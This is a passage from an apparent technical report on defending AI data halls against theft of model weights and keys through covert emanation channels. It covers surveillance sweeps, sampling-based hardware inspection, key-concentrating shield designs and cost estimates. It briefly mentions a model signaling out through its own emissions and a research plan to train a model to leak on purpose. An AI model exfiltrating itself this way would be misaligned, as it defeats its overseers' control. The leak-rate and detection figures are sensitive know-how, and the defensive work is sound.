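Software on the server can look for the activity that causes a signal. In *SATAn*, Guri recorded each program's disk operations per second and its share of the disk's time, and the transmitting program showed a clearly different pattern from a web browser. But malware can run inside a trusted program, and he considers it very hard to separate malicious from legitimate disk activity in real time.

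A separate sensor knows much less about what the server is doing, but malware on the server can't bypass it.

| Behavior | What software on the server can report | What a separate sensor can report |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Draw of each accelerator, matched to a job | Total draw of the rack |
| Fans | Speed according to the management controller | Actual speed, from vibration or a sensor on the fan |
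| Disks | Which program reads and writes, and how often | Radio emissions, with little clue to their cause |
| Hidden transmitter | Nothing | Its signal, if strong enough |

Management-controller telemetry and physical sensors work best together. If the controller reports a steady fan speed while a vibration sensor measures changing speeds, one of them is faulty or compromised. This mismatch has few innocent explanations, so an alarm based on it should produce far fewer false positives than one based on power levels alone.

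A network of sensitive receivers inside the hall would also be useful to a thief, so its recordings have to stay within the protected area. Only the alarms should leave, at a fixed and slow rate. MIRI suggests setting the monitoring equipment's electronics in clear resin filled with reflective particles to reveal tampering. Inspectors record the particle pattern and can later check whether anyone has disturbed it. This doesn't reveal tampering that happened during manufacture.

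Optical links are cheaper to monitor because they can share a sensor. MIRI proposes connecting one sensor to many fibers through a switch that chooses among them at random. With 64 fibers, the sensor monitors each one about 1.6% of the time. If it recognizes the signal, it would almost certainly detect a theft of weights that lasts for months, but it would usually miss a burst of a tenth of a second.

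Someone also has to act on an alarm. The Department of Defense's *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* (2014) allows commanders of sensitive facilities to install permanent monitoring only if they also pay for an alert response capability and plans for using it. An AI operator might want the system to respond automatically, since a key can leak within seconds. Stopping a training job 13 times a day would be intolerable, but replacing the keys that often would be much less disruptive. The system should therefore replace the keys automatically and leave the decision to stop the racks to a person.

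### What a sweep team does

A technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM) sweep can find a device that monitoring misses because it is switched off or only listens. The detailed US military procedure, the Department of Defense's *The Conduct of Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* (2015), is a controlled document. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures* (2024) explains the public side of a sweep at the department's headquarters. It calls the full search a survey, and uses "inspection" for a narrower check of new equipment or alterations. Together with the military's public instruction, it gives this sequence:

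1. The customer requests the sweep from outside the area, over a secure line. Nobody mentions it inside, because an eavesdropper who heard about it could switch off the device and make it much harder to find.
2. The program's managers decide whether the site is a likely and feasible target.
3. Staff carry on as usual during the search. They leave computers and printers on, stay in the room, and write down any question for the technicians on paper.
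4. The team searches the area with instruments, by hand and by eye.
5. If the team finds a suspicious device, it leaves the device in place. Guards secure the area, and work continues without classified discussions. The security manager lists everyone who knows about the find.
6. The team reports within 30 business days. The customer then has 90 business days to fix the problems, accept the risk or dispute the findings.

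Murray (2025), a commercial specialist, lists in *The TSCM Inspection Process* what the search in step 4 looks for, including transmitters with dead batteries, signals sent over power lines, infrared transmitters, ultrasonic microphones and cameras that store video on a memory card. Devices may be hidden in places such as hollow walls, false ceilings and ordinary objects like power strips. Murray arranges the tests to overlap so that each one checks the others.

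Step 5 makes sense for a government, which may want to learn who planted the device or feed it false information. It is riskier for an AI hall, because a receiver left in place can keep collecting data from the racks. The operator would first have to replace the keys and switch the nearby racks to work that involves no protected model. Laboratory analysis also takes time. The National Security Agency aims to give a preliminary analysis within 10 business days and a final one within 60.

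### Sweeping a hall with 400 running racks

The most troublesome requirement in a data hall is keeping equipment running during a sweep. This prevents a thief from noticing the sweep, but the running racks hide what the team is looking for. The table compares common search methods based on how the instruments work.

| Method | In an office | In the reference hall |
|---|---|---|
| Radio search | Few transmitters to rule out | Emissions from 400 racks, and from jammers if there are any |
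| Nonlinear junction detector | Finds electronics in a wall, even switched off | Responds to every rack, so it works only on walls, ceiling and bare floor |
| Thermal camera | A warm device shows up on a cool wall | Racks and pipes are warm everywhere |
| Search by hand | Furniture and a few computers | 400 racks, 120 coolant pipes and 20 filter boxes |

A nonlinear junction detector transmits a radio signal and picks up the harmonics that semiconductors return. It is probably the best tool against a dormant receiver because it can detect unpowered devices, but in a full hall it can't distinguish that receiver from the thousands of legitimate chips nearby.

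An operator can avoid much of this by sweeping the hall before the racks arrive. The Department of Energy offers advice before and during construction, and inspects equipment before it enters regularly swept areas. In the reference hall, the operator would search the bare walls and ceiling thoroughly, then check every rack, spare tray and tool at the door. MIRI also proposes placing a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which would shatter if someone drilled up through the floor.

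A later sweep of the running hall would be slower. If two people needed half an hour to search the outside of a rack and its cables, they would need 200 hours for the 400 racks, and five pairs could finish in a week. This estimate doesn't include searching inside the servers.

A sweep's result doesn't last long either. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The Air Force Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM) Program* (2019), a sweep gives only "reasonable assurance" that an area is free of active devices, and uncontrolled visitors, new equipment or construction can undo that assurance afterwards. In a hall where technicians replace hardware daily or hourly, a sweep gives little assurance about the next month unless the operator controls every part and person that comes in. The Air Force ranks physical, personnel and industrial security as the most effective obstacles to a planted device.

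### How often to sweep, and who should do it

US government guidance sets no fixed interval for TSCM sweeps. The Department of Defense bars automatic repeat sweeps and bases approval on a threat analysis. The Air Force usually sweeps a site once, and commanders can ask for another sweep if they suspect a penetration or the threat grows. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires security inspections of secure rooms at least every five years and self-inspections every year, but these are not TSCM sweeps. For an AI hall, sweeps would make sense at the end of construction, when the racks are replaced, and after any unexplained alarm.

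Finding a trustworthy sweep team is harder for a company than for a government. Only government-sponsored teams may sweep the intelligence community's secure rooms, and the Air Force forbids its commanders to hire commercial teams because doing so could compromise security. Military practitioners must complete a basic course, take at least 40 hours of further training a year and hold a Top Secret clearance. A company that can't get government help has to vet a private firm itself, then let it bring sensitive radio receivers into the data hall.

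The military instruction also gives trained practitioners full administrator rights on the computer systems they examine. An AI operator should not copy this in a Weight Enclave, where a bribed sweeper with those rights could do more damage than a planted microphone.

### How many racks to open

Neither a sweep nor a radio monitor reliably finds a silent part inside a server, so inspectors have to open some of the machines. If a fraction p of the racks contain a hidden part, and inspectors check n racks at random, the chance of finding at least one is

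P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

MIRI's formula assumes that every check succeeds. If a check finds the part only with probability d, p × d replaces p. The table applies both versions to the reference hall. The last column assumes perfect checks and accounts for inspectors not opening the same rack twice.

| Racks with a hidden part | Chance of finding one by opening 10 racks | Same, if each check misses half | Racks to open for a 95% chance |
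|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (10%) | 65% | 40% | 28 |
| 4 (1%) | 10% | 5% | 211 |
| 1 (0.25%) | 2.5% | 1% | 380 |

Sampling therefore protects weights much better than keys. In the earlier example where each of the 50 units sends a different fiftieth of the model, the attacker needs an altered rack in every unit, or 12.5% of the hall's racks. Opening 10 racks at random would find at least one altered rack 74% of the time, and opening 20 would do so 93% of the time. A thief who wants a key needs only one altered rack, so the operator would have to open nearly all the racks to be confident of finding it. Opening racks would not detect malicious code that transmits using ordinary parts.

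Choosing individual trays at random is better than choosing whole racks. Ten racks contain 180 compute trays, which would take about 90 hours to open at half an hour each. If a bad batch from the factory filled four racks, opening 10 random racks would find it 10% of the time, while opening the same number of trays at random across the hall would find it 84% of the time. The two methods are about equally likely to find isolated altered trays. Opening scattered trays interrupts more racks, so operators should combine the checks with planned maintenance.

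Technicians can also inspect every compute tray they remove for repair, at little extra cost. If they replace one a day, they cover about 5% of the hall's trays in a year. These trays aren't a random sample, since an altered tray may be no more likely to fail than any other.

### X-rays and teardowns

Inspectors can find an undeclared drive or an extra circuit board by opening the server, but they need an X-ray to find a part buried in a connector or between the layers of a board. Metal absorbs more of the beam than plastic, so the image shows the copper tracks, solder joints and chips, and inspectors compare it with an image of a known good unit. MIRI describes this as established practice for detecting counterfeit electronics, and notes that the SL5 Standard calls for X-ray examination alongside material analysis and electrical testing.

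If an attacker altered the manufacturer's design files, every unit, including the reference, would contain the same extra part and all the images would match. Comparing units with one another works best against tampering with a few machines, but that is also when random sampling is most likely to miss it. Checking against the original design documents would help if the manufacturer shares them and the attacker hasn't changed them too. Changes within a chip are far too small to appear in an X-ray of a whole board. In a liquid-cooled tray, technicians would also have to remove the copper cold plates before imaging, because the plates absorb much of the beam.

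Destructive teardown is more thorough, because a laboratory can cut parts open, grind chips down layer by layer and take as long as it likes. MIRI estimates that each teardown of a 10-rack sample would disassemble or destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. It suggests destroying selected components instead. Optical transceivers are a good candidate because they cost only hundreds of dollars each. If 1% of a large stock were altered, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered unit about 95% of the time, and destroying the sample would cost at most $300,000.

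MIRI is unsure whether even full teardowns favor the defender. Its case for teardowns is based on an intuition that intelligence services would know what to look for.

### Whom inspection deters

Inspection can also discourage an attacker from trying. Suppose that a successful theft is worth V to the attacker, that discovery prevents the theft and costs him L, and that P is the chance of discovery. The attempt is worthwhile unless

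L > V × (1 − P) / P

If the chance of discovery is 74%, a penalty of about a third of a theft's value is enough to deter it, but at 2.5% the penalty has to be 39 times that value. An owner who would lose everything under a treaty might face a penalty that large, but someone stealing a single key probably doesn't.

MIRI proposes withholding information to raise the attacker's estimate of P. A defender can announce that its sensors exceed a certain sensitivity without saying by how much, or take hardware to a laboratory whose methods the attacker doesn't know. This costs little, but it works less well if the attacker has an insider on the monitoring staff.

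Some attackers would go ahead despite the risk of discovery. The U.S. Air Force suggests that adversaries may turn to technical surveillance because hacking and human sources have failed, or to demonstrate "will or capability". A service whose other methods have failed has no easier way to get the data, and one making a demonstration may not mind being found. Inspection deters best when a discovery leads to a particular person. An employee who carries a receiver into the hall risks arrest at the door. A part hidden at a factory may pass through several companies before anyone finds it, and investigators may not be able to tell which company was responsible.

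## Shielding only the systems that hold the keys

Inspectors would have to open nearly all 400 racks to find one that a thief had altered to leak a key. That would matter less if almost none of the racks held a key worth stealing. An operator can get close to this by keeping the weights encrypted wherever someone could copy them and reserving the strongest shielding for the key-management enclave, the few machines that create, store and release encryption keys.

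RAND (2024) advised AI companies to centralize all copies of their weights on a limited number of access-controlled, monitored systems. The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes weights that stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the server. No one seems to have published a data-hall design that combines these measures with selective shielding, so the version here is hypothetical. It puts four shielded racks in the reference hall. Two of them, in separate rooms, manage the keys. The other two hold the encryptors for links to other sites and the gateways that send weights to the accelerators.

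The argument for stopping at four racks has three premises:

1. Keys are small enough to leak through slow channels, and weights are not.
2. A few machines can hold all the keys.
3. A leaked key is useless without a copy of the encrypted weights.

### Keys are small, but weights aren't always large

Almost any covert channel can leak a 256-bit key within minutes. Whether weights are too large to leak depends on the hall. At the 100,000 bit/s that the memory-chip channel reached through concrete, one sender would need two and a half years to leak a terabyte, but 50 senders, one in each unit, would need less than three weeks. The hall therefore still needs a shield when the key machines are shielded, but that shield only has to hold the hall's total leakage to about 25,000 bit/s instead of stopping a key from leaking.

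Some weights are also small, because a company can improve a model by training a compact add-on, called an adapter, without changing the original weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists this kind of fine-tuning among the cheap techniques that can bring large gains in capability. A thief who already has the original model needs only the adapter, and a 100-megabyte adapter would leak in about nine hours at 25,000 bit/s.

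### Keys exist all over the hall

A few machines cannot hold all the keys. According to a white paper from the AI company Anthropic, running a model requires full access to its weights, because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet fast enough. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues propose, each accelerator receives encrypted weights and decrypts them internally, so all 28,800 accelerators need keys. The design also encrypts all traffic between accelerators. If each pair of accelerators in a rack shared its own key, a rack would have 2,556 such keys and the hall more than a million.

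Most of these keys are worth very little, because each opens only a small amount of data that is hard to get.

| Key | Where it exists | What it opens | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master key | Key-management enclave | Every stored copy of the weights | One stolen drive or backup |
| Code-signing key | Key-management enclave | The Weight Enclave, to the thief's own code | A way to get the code in |
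| Link key | Encryptors at the edge of the site | Traffic between sites | A tap on the fiber |
| Load key | One rack | One transfer of weights to that rack | A recording of the transfer |
| Interconnect key | Two accelerators | Traffic between those two | A tap inside the rack |
| Identity key | Each accelerator | Anything the key machines would send that accelerator | A connection to the key machines |

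The four shielded racks can hold the master, code-signing and link keys. The other three kinds have to exist in the hall.

The identity key is the most worrying of those three. The manufacturer builds it into the chip so the accelerator can prove what it is, and the operator can't change it. Thiergart and colleagues call this identity unforgeable, which is true only while the key stays secret. Someone who has the key could pose as a genuine accelerator and request the weights. The air gap blocks such requests from outside, but malicious code on the hall's own network could make them. The key machines should therefore accept requests made with each identity key only from that chip's rack, and only once per load. If an identity key leaks, the operator has to retire the chip.

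### How a thief gets the encrypted weights

The third premise is correct, because encrypted weights and their key are each useless without the other. But this protects the operator less than it seems to, because large transfers of encrypted weights between Weight Enclaves go by drive, and a drive can go missing. An operator whose adversary is a state should assume that the state already has an encrypted copy.

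Replacing a master key protects only drives stolen after the change, because the old key still opens any copy stolen before it. The operator has to destroy the old key and hope that nobody has leaked it. A leak can't be undone, which is the best reason to put master keys behind the strongest shield.

A load key is harder to exploit because the data it decrypts crosses the hall's internal network once, and a thief would have to carry a terabyte recording of that data out of the building to use the key.

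### Making a leaked key worth less

A hardware security module is a hardened computer that creates keys and uses them internally. A server can have the module decrypt data but can't read the key, so malicious code on the server has no key to send. That code could still use the module to decrypt everything, so the module should limit requests. If 400 racks each load the weights once a day, the module can reject any request after the 400th that day.

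The SL5 Standard requires encryptors on links between sites to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. A module at that level must erase its secrets if someone opens its cover, but this doesn't stop an attacker who never opens it. The module could contain a hidden transmitter, or an eavesdropper could infer the key from its emissions, an attack that IAPS lists among the neglected threats to AI hardware. The shield around the four racks is mainly for these two cases.

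Protected key storage does a similar job inside the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues require keys to be stored in a separate secure element that the server's main processor can't read. If the accelerator's decryption circuit takes the key straight from that element, programs running on the accelerator can't read it either. They can access only the decrypted weights, which are much larger than a key, so the only small thing software can send from those chips is its own data. Stealing a key then requires hidden hardware in the chip or a side channel. Current accelerators fall short of this. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for model weights eighth in importance among AI security priorities.

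In the four-rack design, a gateway decrypts the stored weights and encrypts them again for each rack with a new load key, a session key that is deleted after the transfer. No accelerator therefore ever holds a key that can decrypt a stolen drive. Reloading a one-terabyte model into all 400 racks within ten minutes would take about 14 gateway servers with 400 Gbit/s links. The gateways handle decrypted weights, so they belong in the shielded racks.

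During training, the accelerators regularly save the changing weights, but they can do this without holding any lasting secret. For each save, the accelerator creates a new key, encrypts the weights with it, and then encrypts that key with the enclave's public key. Only the enclave has the private key needed to decrypt that key.

Short lifetimes force a thief to leak more keys. If a link changes its key every T seconds, a thief who wants all its traffic must leak

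256 / T bits per second

If keys change every minute, leaking all of them takes 4.3 bit/s, so a channel that carries 0.14 bit/s would get about 3% of them. The keys have to be independent, because if each key is calculated from the one before, a single leak exposes all later traffic. Malicious code can still save a key and leak it after it expires, so short lifetimes work best with hardware that never lets software read the key. The SL5 Standard sets no key lifetimes.

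An operator who doesn't want gateways can divide the stored weights into many pieces, each with its own random key. The racks still hold all the keys while they load the model, but a thief has to leak every one of them. The table shows how this affects a thief who already has the encrypted copy of a one-terabyte model.

| Pieces | Size of each | Total size of the keys | Time at 1 bit/s | Time at 5,000 bit/s |
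|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 terabyte | 32 bytes | 4 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 gigabyte | 32 kilobytes | 3 days | 51 seconds |
| 1 million | 1 megabyte | 32 megabytes | 8 years | 14 hours |
| 1 billion | 1 kilobyte | 32 gigabytes | 8,100 years | 1.6 years |

A billion keys add only about 3% to the stored data. The master key that encrypts all the piece keys is still a single small target, and it has to stay in the enclave.

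The other kind of splitting divides one key into shares. To split a key K, a machine picks a random number A of the same length and computes B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Either share alone reveals nothing about K, but A ⊕ B gives K back. If two machines each keep one share, a thief needs a working sender in both. Thiergart and colleagues already want split knowledge among people, so that no single employee can release the weights. The same principle could apply to machines if two security modules from different suppliers encrypted the piece keys one after the other, so that decrypting them takes both master keys. If each module had an independent 1% chance of leaking its key in a year, the chance of both leaking in the same year would be 0.01%. The chances would be far from independent if both modules came from the same supplier.

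### What else is small and valuable

None of these measures protects secrets that are as easy to leak as a key but that the racks have to use in readable form. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights ranging from a prompt format explainable in a few sentences to a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. They note that some of the most valuable ideas are compact and lack the "size defense" that protects weights. If each unit of the reference hall leaked 100 bit/s, a 500-byte description of a training trick would get out in 40 seconds and a two-megabyte pipeline in about two days.

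Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A stolen idea can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Its value also fades. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so rivals will often find the same improvement themselves.

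Every rack that serves a model also holds prompts and answers in readable form. Thiergart and colleagues count them among the assets to protect, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. At 17 bits per token, 100 million tokens of a model's private reasoning would take four days to leak at 5,000 bit/s. It is uncertain how much a rival would gain from that many tokens.

These assets are a serious objection to shielding only the key machines, but shielding every rack would protect them only partly, because ideas also exist on researchers' laptops, in documents and in people's heads. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human spying as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include shielding against emanations only at the two highest of their five security levels, alongside limits on researchers'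 travel and communication, and they accept that a company may reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its ideas. An operator that lets its researchers talk freely at conferences would gain little from installing 800 shielded doors to protect their methods.

### Four shielded racks against 400

Read literally, the SL5 Standard's rule on shielded racks covers all 400 racks in the reference hall but not the machines that only manage keys. Operators may shield those machines if they find it necessary in their own threat analysis. A later version of the standard should require operators to shield them first.

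The table compares the work involved, using the earlier estimates for doors and testing. It assumes that failures are spread evenly over the racks.

| | 4 racks | 400 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | 8 | 800 |
| Length of edge that opens | 46 m | 4,600 m |
| Bad doors, if one in 100 seals badly | 8% chance of any | About 8 |
| Test points | 152 | 15,200 |
| Testing time for one crew | 7 working days | Nearly 3 years |
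| Shield opened for a repair, if the hall has one failure a day | Every 100 days | Every day |
| Heat inside | Perhaps 20 kW in total | 54 MW in total |

Because few systems hold the keys, operators can also add defenses that are impractical across the whole data hall, such as paired battery banks, magnetic noise loops and tape over the indicator lights.

The four racks should also stand inside a shielded hall. By the earlier estimate, a 100 dB rack alone falls 42 dB short of what is needed to keep a key from leaking for a year. A 60 dB hall shield would bring the total to roughly 160 dB, 18 dB more than necessary. If a hidden transmitter were 30 dB stronger than the estimate assumes, the two shields would keep a key from leaking for about three weeks. If the operator changed the master key every week, the thief would get at most one key in three. These figures are for radio and for a receiver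 outside the hall. Only the rack's 100 dB of shielding would protect against a receiver planted next to the racks.

Shielding all 400 racks protects the master keys no better than the four-rack design does. It does protect the prompts, code and ideas in those racks from a receiver in the hall, and it addresses the risk, raised by Thiergart and colleagues, of a model signaling through its own emissions. The four-rack design doesn't address that risk, because the model runs in the other 400 racks. The evidence for the risk is thin. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp*, a project page from a research training program, describes plans to attach sensors to a data-center accelerator and train a model to leak on purpose, but reports no results.

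### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's August 2026 design for a facility that runs finished models aims to protect weights, algorithms and users' data from the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND would check the protocols between those parts with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified. RAND judges that operators could build such facilities today with proven technology, while the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the SL5 Standard, is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

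RAND's summary of the design lists no measures against emanations and gives no location for the keys. Its other measures would help indirectly, because fixed software leaves fewer places to hide a malicious sender and restricted access keeps receivers away. But a data diode controls only the cable it is installed on, and a proof about a protocol doesn't cover radio emissions from the chip that runs it. The accelerators would still process decrypted weights, so the facility would need a shield around the hall, as any other facility would.

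Keys are easier to concentrate in a few systems when a hall runs a fixed model. If the operator loads a model once a month, the racks need their load keys for perhaps an hour and can then delete them. A training hall constantly saves new weights, so it can't go a month without using keys.

| Design | Master keys | Weights on the racks | Ideas, prompts and code on the racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-management enclave alone | Strongest shield | Size, if a hall shield limits the total leak | Hall shield only |
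| SL5 Standard | Inside the Red Zone; rack shield optional | Rack shield and Red Zone | Rack shield and Red Zone |
| RAND's design | Not described | Partitions, diodes and restricted access | Partitions, diodes and restricted access |

The best choice depends on what the hall does. If it serves finished models, four shielded racks inside a shielded hall protect the most damaging secrets, and the operator can spend the savings on securing the link that carries the answers. The SL5 Standard is written mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research. In that company's hall, the models write the new ideas, and any rack may hold one short enough to leak through a slow channel in a minute, so the racks also need protection from receivers inside the hall. The eight-rack boxes discussed earlier would provide much of that protection with 100 doors instead of 800.

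## What each measure costs for tens of thousands of accelerators

MIRI estimates that the parts for each of those eight-rack boxes would cost $35,000 to $150,000, at most half a percent of the price of the racks inside. Operators also have to account for construction time, yearly running costs, and the computing they lose when racks stand idle or repairs take longer. In a hall full of $4 million racks, the lost computing can outweigh parts, construction time, and running costs combined.

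### What MIRI's estimate includes

MIRI assumes $4 million per rack, which makes a unit worth $32 million and puts its range at 0.1% to 0.5% of that. For the reference hall:

- Low estimate: 50 × $35,000 = $1.75 million
- High estimate: 50 × $150,000 = $7.5 million
- Racks: 400 × $4 million = $1.6 billion

The boxes would add between $61 and $260 to the cost of each accelerator, whose share of the rack price is about $55,600.

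Steel adds little to the cost, since the raw sheet for one box costs $310 to $445, or at most $22,000 for the hall. MIRI expects power filters to be the largest cost, perhaps along with the jamming and monitoring electronics. It had trouble pricing the filters because manufacturers mostly build them to order by hand. For the low end of its range, it added up the cost of a filter's main components and doubled the sum to cover assembly and testing. A unit has 64 power cables, so even the high estimate allows at most $2,300 per cable, or less than $800 for each of the three or more filters a cable needs. An operator should compare filter quotes with that figure before relying on the estimate.

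MIRI made this estimate as part of a three-week survey and calls it a work in progress. The prices also assume mass production for AI clusters worldwide, so an operator buying for one hall would probably pay more.

The parts estimate excludes several large costs. MIRI expects guarding and inspection to cost more than the enclosures. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about $440,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. Four posts would cost as much each year as the low estimate for the hall's parts. Tearing down a sample of 10 racks could destroy $40 million of hardware, more than five times the high estimate for parts.

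The total can't include optical regeneration for a training hall either. MIRI estimates that the hundreds of transceivers each unit needs would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers, which is more than the entire range above. At 500 transceivers per unit and $500 each, they would cost $250,000 per unit and $12.5 million for the hall. The published range therefore fits a hall that runs trained models better than one that trains them.

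### Prices that buyers have paid

No public contract seems to cover a shielded room with eight working AI racks inside. The closest purchases are test chambers in which laboratories measure equipment's radio emissions. The US Navy awarded $401,040 for one in September 2025 (BidPulsar, *EMI Chamber*, 2025). A year earlier, it awarded $1,161,574 just to upgrade another (SAM Daily, *Electromagnetic Compatibility (EMC) Chamber Upgrade*, 2024). CanadaBuys' *EMC Shielded Test Enclosure* lists an 11-month contract starting in April 2026 for CAD 1,304,406.60, a little under US$1 million.

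At the two Navy prices, fifty rooms would cost $20 million or $58 million, which is 1.3% or 3.6% of the price of the racks and roughly three to eight times MIRI's high estimate. The comparison is loose because test chambers vary widely in size and often have a lining of radio-absorbing foam that a server room doesn't need, but they don't have to carry 1.1 MW through their walls.

Prices for shielded racks that can hold an AI system are even harder to find. A Navy supply center paid $49,774 for a shielding enclosure in 2021, according to HigherGov's *RF Shielding Enclosure* (2021). If a shielded rack cost the same, 400 of them would cost about $20 million. A shielded AI rack might cost more because it also needs openings for 135 kW of power and for coolant.

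The federal award notice *Two (2) commercially available Modular Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs)* (2022) lists $803,801 for two secure rooms, or about $402,000 each. The four-rack design for protecting keys needs two separate rooms and four enclosures at $49,774 each, for a total of about $1 million. If each enclosure cost as much as the Navy's 2025 test chamber, the total would be $2.4 million, or 0.15% of the price of all the data center's racks.

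Fabric tents are the cheapest shielded enclosures. The award notice *Faraday Tent Enclosure* (2022) lists one at $23,821, and GovContractFinder's *Travis AFB CA* (2026) lists an order of several at $65,398. A tent can't replace a steel room that has to last for years, but a few might cover racks while technicians have the doors open. No one seems to have tested this in a data hall.

Sweeps are a recurring cost, and trained people cost far more than equipment. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid $103,150 for one kit of search equipment (GovContractFinder, *Tactical TSCM Kit*, 2025). A 2025 award of about $20.7 million pays for sweeps and emanation work for the organization that protects US nuclear weapons sites (GovContractFinder, *R-TSCM, TEMPEST for Defense Nuclear Security Organization (NA-70)*, 2025). If the award covers eight sites for five years, which is only a guess, each site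 costs about $500,000 a year.

### Shielding a whole hall

The most detailed public estimate for a building-sized shield seems to be the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980). It prices a welded steel shield against nuclear electromagnetic pulses for a military command building 200 feet long, 60 feet wide and 20 feet high. Installing the shield inside a new building would have cost $910,000 at Chicago prices in December 1979. Labor made up 78% of the cost before the contractor's markup, mostly because welding seams is slow.

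The command building's floor, walls and ceiling come to about 3,200 m², and the reference hall's to 4,900 m², or 1.53 times as much. US prices have risen roughly 4.5-fold since 1979. Together these give

$910,000 × 1.53 × 4.5 ≈ $6.3 million

This is 0.4% of the price of the racks, or about $220 per accelerator. The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the filters and surge protectors where cables enter. The command building also had one power conduit and a few pipes, while the reference hall has 20 supplies and 120 coolant pipes.

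The more recent *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, estimates that its strongest level of protection, at least 80 dB, would add 1% to 5% to the cost of a new system. Protection of 30 dB can cost far less than 1% at many sites. These figures can be consistent with the 1980 estimate, in which the shield cost almost twice as much as the $475,000 building around it. A shield that costs more than a concrete shell can still cost little compared with the electronics inside.

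Applying CISA's range to $1.6 billion of racks gives $16 million to $80 million. The high figure is more than $16,000 per square meter of steel, compared with about $1,300 in the scaled 1980 estimate. CISA's percentages probably don't carry over to a building whose contents cost this much, and its strongest level also covers things unrelated to covert channels, such as a month of protected fuel. The low figure is a reasonable high estimate for the hall's shield, including its doors and pipe openings.

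The Defense Nuclear Agency asked for designs at 30, 60 and 100 dB, but its engineers produced only one welded design. Thinner sheet buckles during welding, so they chose 3 mm steel, which is already thick enough for 100 dB. The SL5 Standard leaves open whether attenuation should be full or reduced, but this choice makes little difference to the price of a welded wall and matters more for doors, filters and testing.

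The engineers also sketched a cheaper shield, in which workers fasten overlapping galvanized sheets to the concrete with explosive-driven pins and spray the seams with zinc. They estimated that it would cost $340,000, which scales to $2.3 million for the hall. They had no measurements of its performance and doubted that the floor seams would survive heavy loads. Racks are very heavy, so at least the floor should be welded.

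Buildings larger than the reference hall can be shielded. ETS-Lindgren's *Public Utility Project* (2025) describes a two-story shielded building of about 84,000 square feet, nearly four times the reference hall's floor area, with panel walls and a welded floor. A tender on BidNet Direct seeks shield tests for a building about twice that size. Neither source gives a price.

### Time and idle racks

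The Defense Nuclear Agency estimated that the new shield took about 27,000 hours of work on site and another 7,400 in the workshop. Scaled to the reference hall, the site work comes to nearly 42,000 hours. A crew of 40 working 40 hours a week would need 26 weeks, and one test crew would need another seven weeks for each of the two rounds of measurements.

The cost of this time depends on whether the racks have already been delivered. If the hall's racks lose all their value over four years, they lose $400 million a year, or about $1.1 million a day. A shield that delays the opening by a week therefore costs more in idle racks than in steel and welding, and a 26-week delay would cost about $200 million. An operator who plans the shield from the start and schedules rack deliveries to match can avoid most of this loss, because other trades can start work in the sections the welders have finished.

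Repairs take longer inside a shield, but the delay costs much less. Suppose technicians go in once an hour, in pairs, and the double doors and searches add ten minutes to each repair. Each year, the extra labor would cost about $290,000 at $100 an hour, and the racks under repair would lose up to $170,000 worth of computing.

### Doors, electricity and slower chips

Doors account for 78% of the 20 years of upkeep in the Defense Nuclear Agency's estimate. Under its schedule, staff inspect them weekly, clean them monthly and test them twice a year, which takes about 46 hours per door per year.

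| Shield | Doors | Hours a year | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hall | 6 | 270 | $27,000 |
| 50 eight-rack boxes | 100 | 4,600 | $460,000 |
| 400 racks | 800 | 36,500 | $3.6 million |

The hours in the last row equal about 19 full-time jobs. The second and third rows are high estimates, because rack doors might need less attention than doors that people walk through, and MIRI's boxes don't aim for 100 dB. Even at a quarter of the hours, 400 racks would still need far more than one hall.

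The operator needs wide doors to move racks in and out, and these are another maintenance problem. In the trade magazine gb&d, the door maker AMBICO says that older pairs of shielded doors needed a removable center post, which took hours to take out and affected the seals. Its newer design attaches the seal to one of the doors, so both can open at once. Its example attenuation figures are 25 to 40 dB, far below 100 dB.

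Filters take up space, according to a vendor-linked article in Power Systems Design, and waste electricity. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, losses of 1.1 MW in the hall's filters would cost about $700,000 a year. The extra electricity for a 90% power floor, up to 5.7 MW, would cost up to $3.5 million a year.

Slowing the chips costs more than either. Dummy workloads caused measured slowdowns of up to 3% on the 100 MW-scale cluster and up to 5% with Microsoft's version. In the reference hall, these would waste as much as $12 million and $20 million of computing a year, respectively. Even $12 million is about twice the low estimate for the hall's shield. The capacitors in GB300 racks avoid this loss.

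Paired battery banks also avoid it, but the whole hall would need 27 MWh of storage, which would cost about $7 million at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour. Paired banks for only a few key machines would cost less than $1,000.

### Building in or retrofitting

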